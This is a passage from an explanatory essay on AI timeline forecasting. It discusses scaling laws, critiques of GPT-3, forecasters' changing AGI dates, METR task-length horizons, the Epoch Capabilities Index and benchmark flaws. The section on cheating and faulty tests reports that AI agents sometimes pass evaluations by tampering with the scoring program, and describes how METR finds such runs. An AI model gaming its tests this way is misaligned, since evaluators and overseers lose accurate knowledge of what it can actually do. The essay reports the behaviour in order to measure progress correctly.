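In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected one part of this work. Kaplan's team had recommended spending extra compute mostly on bigger models, so that a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team found that model size and training text should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2. They demonstrated this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher after training with the same compute on more than four times as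 much text.

The correction meant that GPT-3 and its imitators were too large for the amount of text they were trained on, so developers could get better models for the same money. It also made the supply of text a more pressing limit. Gwern (2022) concluded in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that parameter counts would stop climbing and that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would remain the largest model of the standard kind.

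### From loss to ability

Forecasters want to know what future models will be able to do, but the formula predicts only their loss. Gwern asked whether anybody knew what abilities a further drop in loss would bring, and answered "Not that I know of."

One difficulty is that important knowledge can have a tiny effect on a model's average prediction error. Gwern gives the example of a model that guesses at random whether to write "he" or "she" after a woman's name. Always choosing correctly would improve its predictions by less than 0.02 bits per character, because these pronouns are a small part of the text. Readers would still notice the difference.

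A second difficulty is that steady improvement at the steps of a long task can look like a sudden new ability at the whole task. Suppose a task has ten steps and any one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish the task 11% of the time. At 90% per step it will finish 35% of the time, and at 99% it will finish 90% of the time.

Gwern used the abilities gained from the last drop in loss to judge what the next one might bring, and calculated that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss. This calculation seems to mix units, because the 3.3 for GPT-2 is in bits, which use base-two logarithms, while the 1.73 for GPT-3 uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the drop was closer to a quarter. If anything, this helps Gwern's case, since a smaller improvement had produced the same new abilities, and another thousandfold increase in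 compute would bring a drop of similar size.

### The case for shorter timelines

The scaling hypothesis, as Gwern states it, is that intelligence comes from simple networks and simple learning rules applied to varied experience on a very large scale. On this view, once researchers have a design that scales, they can keep making it bigger, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well at so many problems.

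Gwern explains why text prediction might be enough by following a model through its training. The model first learns which letters are common, which cuts its error from 8 bits per character to about 5. Learning spelling and punctuation lowers the error to between 3 and 4 bits, and learning associations between words lowers it to under 3. At about 2 bits, its sentences begin to make sense. The error for people is closer to 0.7 bits. Gwern argues that the gap between a good model and a person comes from everything the model still gets wrong, such as whether ice cream in a freezer melts, who in a story is still alive, and what each guest at a dinner party is scheming to do. A model that predicted text as well as people do would have to get all of this right.

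Gwern had long found the argument from scaling logically sound but unconvincing, because progress might have required more text than exists, impossibly large models, or a different design altogether. GPT-3 made these worries less pressing, because the gains from size had continued past the point where Gwern expected them to fade. It also cost only around $5 million to train, so a government or a large company could afford a model a hundred or a thousand times as big.

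Scaling matters to timelines because more spending can bring AGI closer if it mostly needs more computation, whereas its date is very hard to predict if it needs ideas that nobody has had yet. Gwern gave no date for AGI, and wrote that much depended on how fast investment and computing power grew.

Later in 2020, Lukas Finnveden tried to relate loss to ability by plotting the scores of GPT-3 and its smaller relatives on standard language benchmarks against their loss and extending the trends. GPT-3's scores roughly continued the trend of the smaller models, and near-perfect scores seemed to require several orders of magnitude more compute, which a very rich company could afford over a decade or so. The extrapolation didn't support any definite conclusion about AGI, though, since a model could answer every question on those benchmarks and still be unable to do most jobs.

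Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher with a particular interest in robotics, gave dates for AGI in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020). He defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work.

| Chance that AGI has arrived | Irpan's date in 2015 | His date in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2045 | 2035 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2070 |

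Irpan admitted that the exact years came from gut feeling. His thinking had changed because Yudkowsky's essay on fire alarms persuaded him that researchers judge the difficulty of AGI by their current tools and forget that the tools will improve. Small improvements also compound, so ten separate improvements of 26% each make a tenfold gain without a major discovery.

Irpan had also expected a shortage of labelled data to hold the field back. Most successful systems around 2015 learned from examples that people had labelled by hand, and a much larger model seemed to need many more of them. By one published estimate, an image classifier ten times as large needed more than fifty times as many images. GPT-3, however, learned from web text that nobody had labelled. Finally, Irpan raised his guess at how much of the progress towards AGI would come from computing power, from 50% to 65%. Consumers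 worldwide drive demand for better hardware, whereas new ideas depend on a much smaller research community.

Irpan changed his dates partly because he decided that he had been too confident in 2015. The field had surprised him more often than he thought it should have, in both directions, so he spread his probabilities more widely. A wider spread brings the 10% date forward even if the median stays the same and there is no evidence that AI is getting closer. His median moved by only five years. GPT-3 also played a smaller role than the timing suggests, because he had revised his dates before people began trying it out. Their demonstrations prompted him to write the essay. Even afterwards, he gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving within ten years.

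### "A disappointing paper"

The most detailed criticism at the time came from nostalgebraist (2020), an admirer of language models who ran a Tumblr bot built on GPT-2. He published "GPT-3: a disappointing paper" immediately after OpenAI's announcement. In his view, GPT-2 had been the real advance because it showed what a much larger model could do when people didn't yet know, and GPT-3 repeated the demonstration at a larger scale.

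He also doubted that few-shot learning involved real learning. On one set of language tasks, GPT-3 did better with one example than with none, but further examples helped little. For arithmetic, OpenAI had put fifty solved sums in each prompt. He asked what the fiftieth could teach the model that the first forty-nine had not, since anyone who can add doesn't need fifty examples to recognize the task.

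Readers replied that OpenAI had made a risky prediction, that scaling up the same design would keep producing more general abilities, and had now confirmed it. One commenter's confidence that language models could be scaled up successfully rose from 60% to 90%. His probability that some sort of transformative AI was less than five years away rose from about 20% to 30%, though it did not arrive in that time. These changes imply likelihood ratios of 6 and about 1.7, so he treated the result as strong evidence about scaling and much weaker evidence about dates, which seems right.

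The two sides also read the same graphs differently. nostalgebraist saw many tasks on which the gains from size had almost stopped, well below the scores of smaller models with task-specific training. A critic saw tasks on which scores stayed flat until the models reached a certain size and then rose sharply, as on arithmetic above about 7 billion parameters. nostalgebraist thought most of these jumps were noise. One of the tasks he had listed as stuck asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and somebody soon closed half the gap on it by writing a better prompt.

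In *larger language models may disappoint you*, a draft from 2021, nostalgebraist set out the argument he was rejecting in four steps:

1. The loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data.
2. It could fall all the way to the true randomness of text.
3. A model that good would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Models become more capable quickly enough, as the loss falls, for this to matter soon.

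He accepted the first three steps. The fourth could fail if the abilities that matter for AGI depend on the last tiny reduction in loss, which might take an unimaginable amount of compute to achieve. Enthusiasts believed the fourth step because GPT-3 seemed much more intelligent than GPT-2, but he thought they were measuring the difference badly.

A prompt tests both whether a model can do a task and whether it can infer which task the user wants. Larger models improve at both, so a rising score may exaggerate the growth in ability. Experiments with translation from French supported his argument. Without examples, GPT-3 often failed because it didn't attempt a translation, and examples seemed to help mainly by making the request clear. He preferred to train a model briefly on the task itself, which teaches it to apply what it has already learned. BERT-Large, a model about 500 times smaller,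 matched GPT-3's few-shot scores on most of the tasks in OpenAI's paper when trained this way, so those scores were poor evidence of what size had added. He acknowledged that this comparison doesn't show what GPT-3 could have done after the same training.

nostalgebraist predicted that larger models would be useful but banal. They would go longer between absurd mistakes, and the mistakes would remain just as absurd. His example was a summary of a Harry Potter film in which GPT-3 killed the headmaster, Dumbledore, and later had him alive in a hospital wing. He later withdrew some of what he had written. Preliminary results from a large collection of tests had shown abrupt gains on some tasks at around 100 billion parameters, which he had thought almost never happened. He had also assumed that nobody would use prompts for practical work, and OpenAI's decision to sell access to GPT-3 took him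 by surprise.

In August 2020, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, criticized GPT-3's understanding of the everyday world. They gave it the beginnings of short stories and judged its continuations. In one story, the narrator adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 wrote that the narrator was now dead. In another, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette, and the continuation turned to the history of a cremation association. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had learned how words go together without learning much about the things they refer to.

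Some of their judgements were harsh. One critic pointed out that they had marked a sentence as meaningless when the story gave no way to know, and that an odd turn in fiction is not a mistake. A different prompt could also bring out an ability that the first had missed. Gwern recorded many common errors in using GPT-3, and showed that the way it split words into fragments worsened its answers on a variety of tasks. A model that answers one prompt badly may therefore still have knowledge that a good answer to another prompt would show. Still, a model that needs the right phrasing to avoid absurd mistakes is unreliable, and for replacing human workers, reliability matters as much as knowledge.

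### Were these beginner's gains?

By 2022, large models could draw pictures from descriptions and predict protein structures, and many observers thought AI research was accelerating. A first-year doctoral student who worked on machine learning systems argued the opposite. He compared the field to a new weightlifter, who makes fast progress at first, known as "noob gains", because the easy improvements are still available.

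He traced the recent successes to a few advances, nearly all from 2018 or earlier. Graphics chips had become vastly better at the arithmetic neural networks need, free software had made the chips easy to program, and researchers had invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, which suited the chips very well. Since 2018, he argued, rich companies had mostly applied giant transformers to one problem after another. The largest training runs already cost about $10 million, chips were improving more slowly than before, and nobody was willing to spend billions on a run. He concluded that models could not grow a thousandfold again and that progress would have to wait for new ideas.

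Several replies accepted much of this history but disputed the conclusions drawn from it. One reader said that if a single design had produced so many results, a single further advance might produce several more years of them. Another agreed that transformers were crowding out other research, but said this was because they worked on nearly everything, which was itself a reason for shorter timelines. Others questioned the limit on spending, arguing that human labour is so expensive that revenue from a model that could replace some of it would pay for a much larger successor. A forecaster added that serious timeline models already allowed for a slowdown in spending.

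The student's reasoning would have been sound if budgets had stopped growing, but they kept growing. By early 2024, one follower of the field put the cost of the largest runs at $100 million, ten times the student's figure, and they have become much more expensive since. The student's claim about ideas has held up better, because transformers are still at the core of the leading models.

### How Matthew Barnett changed his mind

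In 2021 Matthew Barnett, who later worked at the research organisation Epoch AI, wrote that he found it a little hard to see how transformative AI could arrive within fifty years. He gave three reasons he thought other forecasts neglected. First, new technologies usually take decades to have a wide effect. Second, people in the 1950s and 1960s had overestimated what a chess program would mean for general intelligence, and people now were probably making the same mistake about recent systems. Third, regulation would slow AI down, as it had slowed nuclear power.

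One reader objected that the same three reasons would apply to smartphones or almost any technology, and that they might justify adding five years to a forecast but hardly fifty. Another thought AGI would be different from ordinary technologies. Businesses have to learn how to use a new machine, but an AI that could do every part of a person's job would be more like a highly skilled immigrant, who can find work within weeks. A third argued that competition would keep any country from holding AI back while its rivals used it. Barnett replied by citing nuclear power again. He thought heavy regulation had made it far more expensive than necessary, and that the economic cost had not stopped regulators anywhere.

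In April 2022 he was still offering bets to people with short timelines. That December he published *Updating my AI timelines* (2022). His median for the arrival of transformative AI was now about 2047, and the most likely year was about 2035. He counted it as arriving in the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, or in which an event of similar importance occurs.

Barnett most clearly gave up the premise about generality. He had expected language models to struggle with long chains of reasoning, in which one misunderstanding can spoil everything after it. Using ChatGPT, which OpenAI had just released, convinced him that this was no harder than other problems on which the models were already making progress. He didn't think ChatGPT had major new abilities. Earlier versions of GPT-3 had given him incoherent dialogue, and he now realised that he had been bad at writing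 prompts. One reader saw ChatGPT only as a convenient way to use abilities that GPT-3 already had. Another, whose median was already between 2032 and 2042, had made essentially the same observations as Barnett and concluded that AI was riskier, but not that it would come sooner.

Barnett still expected regulation to delay AI, but he cut the expected delay from twenty years to between three and ten. He also now took seriously the chance that companies would raise their training budgets to between $10 billion and $100 billion, and that AI would speed up its own development. A statistical model he had built gave a median of 2037, which he trusted more than his intuition. He admitted that he was influenced by how many other people had shortened their timelines, though he made some allowance for a bandwagon effect. That allowance is hard to get right because many of those people were reacting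 to the same chatbot.

His definition still reflects the point about deployment, since he thought AI could be general, highly capable and dangerous well before the economy grew by 30% in a year. The 2047 figure also allows for coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that the whole way of thinking is mistaken. Without those, he leaned towards a date before 2039. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives a more recent median estimate of about 2035 to 2040, but for a much lower threshold, American economic growth above 5%.

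### What became of GPT-3's failures

Language models got better at arithmetic soon after 2020, partly because researchers learned to ask them to write out their steps. On one set of word problems, Google's PaLM solved 18% when it had to answer directly and 57% when the prompt showed it how to reason in steps.

The everyday blunders also became rarer, though less consistently. In a later attempt at the lemonade story, GPT-3 wrote that the ash had made the drink more bitter, so the narrator poured it out. A reader of Barnett's post had asked a 2022 version of GPT-3 whether a window would still have broken if only one of two people had thrown a rock at it, and it wrongly answered no. ChatGPT answered such questions well. Another reader tried several models on the window question and on one about a slow policeman chasing a fast thief. Most answered the window question correctly, but many still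 answered that the policeman would have caught the thief if he had not slipped. Adding "let us think" to the window question made two models fail and another succeed.

nostalgebraist's prediction that larger models would still contradict themselves, only less often, has come true in a literal sense. He was wrong to expect so little from the longer stretches of sense between mistakes. Language models can now complete programming tasks that take a skilled person hours, which requires long runs of correct steps. This is not a pure test of the scaling hypothesis, because companies have added other training to next-word prediction, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

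In 2020 Irpan listed the lack of intent or agency among GPT-3's problems, and guessed that adding it would be much harder than it sounded. For some years he seemed to be right. At the end of 2022, one sceptic complained that he still couldn't get a GPT model to order him a USB stick. In early 2024 another lengthened his timelines, partly because agents built on GPT-4 were much worse than its knowledge would suggest. Somebody replied that a model may need to understand its task well enough before supporting software can keep it on track, and that a modest improvement could then make a large difference. Agents have since become able to do long pieces of work with little help.

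Irpan also noted that GPT-3 could not keep learning after training. Gwern predicted in 2022 that larger models would learn continuously as a matter of course if developers kept training them during use. In a later note, he still thought the research supported this, but developers were not yet doing it.

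## Benchmark trends and the length of tasks AI can complete

When AlphaGo won or GPT-3 did arithmetic, people had to decide how much a single result meant. During 2025, many forecasters who argued from the details of AI systems began to track a measured ability across successive models and extrapolate the trend. The trend predicts how the next model will perform, so only a result far above or below it is surprising. Scaling laws had offered such predictions since 2020, but only for a model's prediction error.

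METR measures ability more directly, by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that AI can complete. Its chart became influential, and the AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Nathan Witkin quotes this remark with disapproval in *Against the METR graph*.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) used the trend to test arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which he had found reasonably compelling. Such progress might have brought models to eight-hour tasks by August, but GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. He estimated that task length had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. He concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, but not much faster.

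### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Length here means how long the task takes a person, not how long the AI runs. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person.

The current version has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of them against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one person's hour and another's four hours make a two-hour task. Next, METR connects the model to software that lets it use tools, and runs it six times on each task. A program scores the attempts. METR then fits a logistic curve that relates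 the chance of success, p, to the task's length, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b).

Here h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives two points on the curve for that model, 50% success on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes and 80% on tasks of 27 minutes. These imply a b of about 0.58, which means that halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. The model would complete 60% of tasks half as long as its horizon and 69% of tasks a quarter as long.

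The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so each equal step up the chart multiplies the horizon by the same amount. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals therefore appears as a straight line.

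### From minutes to days

The estimates up to Claude Opus 4.5 in this table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and predate a correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. The last two come from METR's later measurements.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
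| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

By the time of Mythos, the test was nearly too easy to measure the models' abilities. METR added a warning to the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and said that a June estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was not robust.

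*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented new evaluations for METR, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Those figures are second-hand, and time horizons measured on the new tasks may not be strictly comparable with those measured on the old ones.

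### One chart, several dates

Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in April 2026. A working month, or 167 hours, is 10.4 times as long, so reaching it would take 3.4 doublings. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 7.

The estimated doubling time depends on where the fitted line starts. METR gets 196 days from the whole series since 2019, 131 days from models since 2023 and 89 days from models since 2024.

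| Horizon needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month | 10 months, early 2027 | 15 months, mid-2027 | 22 months, early 2028 |
| A working year | 20 months, late 2027 | 30 months, autumn 2028 | 45 months, early 2030 |

Forecasts also depend on the success rate required. At 80% success, Mythos had a horizon of only about 4 hours, so requiring 80% instead of 50% adds two more doublings. A forecaster who requires year-long tasks at 80% and extrapolates from the whole series gets early 2031, while one who requires month-long tasks at 50% and extrapolates from the recent models gets early 2027.

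Forecasters who extrapolate from the recent trend think something changed in 2024, when companies began to scale up reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Those who extrapolate from the longer trend suspect the speedup is temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x year* took a position between the two. It estimated growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year and saw this as suggesting AGI within a few years. But it expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computation and could no longer be scaled up so quickly.

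The recent trend is also less stable, because it is based on fewer models. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, while the estimate for the whole series hardly changed. If the 3.6-month doubling time in November's reports is right, task length is still growing about tenfold a year, so the expected slowdown has not happened. At that rate, the length of tasks models can complete would grow from a working week to a working month in about seven months, which would be spring 2027 counting from Astra's release.

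It remains unclear how long a horizon AGI requires. METR counts only work that people can't simply divide up, so a thousand separate one-hour problems are still one-hour tasks. If most of a year's office work splits into pieces of a few days, AI could do much of it with a horizon far below a year. But METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas long projects usually involve colleagues and changing goals. A model could therefore reach a one-year horizon on METR's tasks and still be a poor substitute for an employee.

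### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful only for a few years, since every model fails at first and every model eventually passes. Epoch AI combines many of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and chooses the values so that the score of each model on each benchmark comes as close as possible to

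1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared through other models that have scores on some of each one's benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Naam's rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. A rise of 15 points a year would then mean a doubling every four months, which is close to METR's recent figures. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because the same models produce both trends and both measures rely heavily on tasks that a computer can score.

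Forecasters disagree about whether progress sped up again in 2026. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best public score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year, which is close to the trend since 2024. Mythos's time horizon had alarmed many people, but Gary Marcus argued in May, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that the model was not far off the trend on this broader index.

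In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz grants that public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks unreleased models rule this out, because Anthropic's internal version of the index, which includes them, has been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before. OpenAI's internal version shows a much smaller difference. The Russian article *OpenAI's AI Agents Already Complete 46% of Short Research Tasks on Their Own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

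These numbers can all be right. Naam points out that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public scores came from catching up with the leading models, and a company that starts behind can double its own rate of improvement without speeding up progress at the frontier. The public scores are good evidence that the faster trend since 2024 has continued, but weak evidence that progress has accelerated further. The evidence for further acceleration comes mainly from one company's internal data.

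It is uncertain how general the speed-up is. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train on the results. It found none on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine learning problems, though there were too few early results to be confident.

Gregory Lewis raises a more basic problem in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. A degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has a scale on which each extra point is the same amount of intelligence. Stretching the upper part of a scale makes steady progress look like acceleration, which is a good reason to distrust any argument that depends only on the shape of the curve. The ECI can still be useful for prediction, because a five-point gain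 has gone with a doubling of task length, whatever a point actually measures.

### A benchmark overtaken: FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Tier 4 contains the hardest, which are research-level. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and solved the last one that no AI had solved. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Epoch had declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

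Scores were also rising quickly across FrontierMath as a whole. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) gives 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd admits he had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, because each roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem. A model whose odds grow at a steady rate gains few percentage points while its score is near zero and many more in the middle of the range. A rise from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by the same factor as a rise from 50% to 95%.

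So a score of 5% on a very hard test is poor evidence that the test will last. Passing the test is harder to interpret as evidence about AGI. The result should have shortened timelines for anyone who had thought research-level mathematics needed a kind of insight that language models lacked. But a forecaster who thought models would master whatever a computer can check, and little else, could have expected it with AGI still far away.

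### Is 50% good enough?

Marcus objects that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address reliability, and he considers unreliability the main weakness of generative AI. Claude Opus 4.5's results support his objection. Its 50% horizon was a record at the time, but its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as that of older models. Extending its curve to 95% success gives a horizon of around two minutes.

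METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects the same at higher reliability. If so, requiring higher reliability only delays the date by a fixed number of doublings. Nobody has tested this at 99%. To do so, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short and almost none of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% even on the easiest.

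People fail at these tasks too, but METR calculates its human times only from successful attempts. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. How much reliability matters also depends on the job. A tool that succeeds half the time may be useful to a programmer who can check its results in a minute, but few people would use it to run a payroll.

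### Few long tasks

Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those. The other lengths are estimates. This is why the interval for the length of tasks Claude Opus 4.6 can complete runs from 5 hours to 66. Lee (2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*) quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical accident.

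Witkin is harsher. He argues that the sample of people used to measure how long tasks take humans is very small and biased towards METR's own peers, and that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published in late November, suggests that such flaws affect the level of the line far more than its slope. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times on a task would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because if every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the slope stays the same. A factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates in the table by three and a half to eight months.

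The slope could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. Long tasks would then look too short compared with easy ones, and the abilities of recent models would be underestimated. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

### Cheating and faulty tests

An AI agent can sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. METR searches for such runs automatically and by hand, and human reviewers decide whether to change the scores. These decisions matter a great deal because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. On the Claude Opus 4.5 curve, doubling the length of a task lowers the success rate from 50% to 40%. If agents had passed by cheating in a tenth of all runs near the horizon, counting those runs as failures would halve the horizon.

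A flawed benchmark can make scores too low or too high. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard coding benchmark, gives models 500 real problems from open-source software projects and runs tests on their solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve. According to Epoch's page on SWE-bench Verified, at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 16% of the benchmark. The audit also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, which makes those models' scores too high. Epoch now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

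FrontierMath also had errors. In June 2026, Epoch addressed faults in 42% of the benchmark's problems, so the 5% score from 2025 and the 97.6% score from 2026 come from different problem sets. No plausible number of bad problems could explain a gap that wide, but errors on this scale could easily reverse the ranking of two models a few points apart.

Work that passes a valid test may still be unusable. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software project maintainers rejected half of the solutions that had passed SWE-bench's tests, for reasons such as poor code quality.

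### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite test of success, and need no knowledge of a particular workplace. METR compares the human times to those of a new employee or an outside contractor, and someone who already knows the project may be far quicker. METR also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running a test.

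Naam tries to measure the gap with data on how researchers at AI companies use agents. He estimates that the 80% horizon on real work is about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If real work follows the same trend from a lower starting point, the gap delays each milestone by 15 months at the 89-day rate, or by nearly three years at the 196-day rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives some support for a shared trend. It reports similar exponential growth, from different levels, in other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer. Naam argues instead that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon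 grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmarks predicted.

The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) show how both could be partly right. Between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A METR-style curve through each month's two points puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grows only from 13 minutes to 16, because agents got much better at long tasks but still failed a fair number of short ones.

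Two points are very few for a curve, and researchers may have begun to give agents harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. Still, this is an important exception to METR's expectation that horizons at different success rates will rise together. Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models to users.

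METR's November evaluations included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When asked to design new AI tests for METR, the models produced none that its staff considered useful.

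## Arguments that current systems lack general intelligence

Many sceptics accept the benchmark results but argue that general intelligence requires an ability that current systems lack, and that a system can do impressive things without it. They disagree about what that ability is.

### Skill and the speed of learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it learns new skills across a range of tasks, allowing for what it already knew and how much practice it had. If two students get the same exam mark, but one studied for a week and the other for three years, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

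François Chollet argued that with enough training data, a developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill, even if it learns very inefficiently. AlphaGo Zero, for example, played 4.9 million practice games. If current systems get their skills this way, those skills are weak evidence of intelligence. A system that learned unfamiliar tasks with as little practice as people need would be evidence against his view that AI lacks general intelligence. By 2024 he was calling language models a dead end for AGI. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* recounts his complaint that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because money was going into language models instead of other approaches.

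Even if Chollet is right about intelligence, AI could still have large effects soon. Employers pay for skill regardless of how a worker acquired it, so a system that learns slowly could transform the economy if companies can teach it most valuable skills by collecting enough data. His definition implies long timelines only if much important work is too varied or too new for anyone to collect the data in advance.

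### Unreliable generalisation

Marcus argues that neural networks generalize poorly beyond their training data. In 1998 he described a simple network trained to copy even numbers written in binary. It copied new even numbers correctly but failed on odd ones, because every number in its training had ended in 0 and it had learned to end every answer in 0.

Marcus thinks language models have the same weakness on a larger scale. They work well on problems like those in their training data and often fail on others. Real work keeps producing unfamiliar problems, so he concludes that adding data will not make these models general. R&D World reports some of his examples, including models that could not label the parts of an elephant and models that drew five hands when asked for three. He would prefer systems made of several specialised parts.

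If models were equally reliable on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, that would count against Marcus's argument. But it is hard to tell which tasks are unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet. After any success, a critic can suggest that the training data contained something similar, so a fair test has to define in advance what counts as new.

### The physical world

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, believes language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. He argues that people learn most of what they know about the physical world by watching and acting, and that text leaves most of this out. In his view, a system that learns mainly from text will therefore lack the understanding of cause and effect it needs for planning.

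In talks in 2023 he added that errors compound, as in the earlier example of a ten-step task. If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of permanently taking an answer off course, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of staying on course, and one of 10,000 tokens has less than one chance in 20,000. The argument is weak because it assumes that errors are permanent. Models that write out their reasoning can notice a mistake and go back, and programming agents can run their code and fix it. They could hardly complete tasks that take a person days if they couldn't correct their mistakes.

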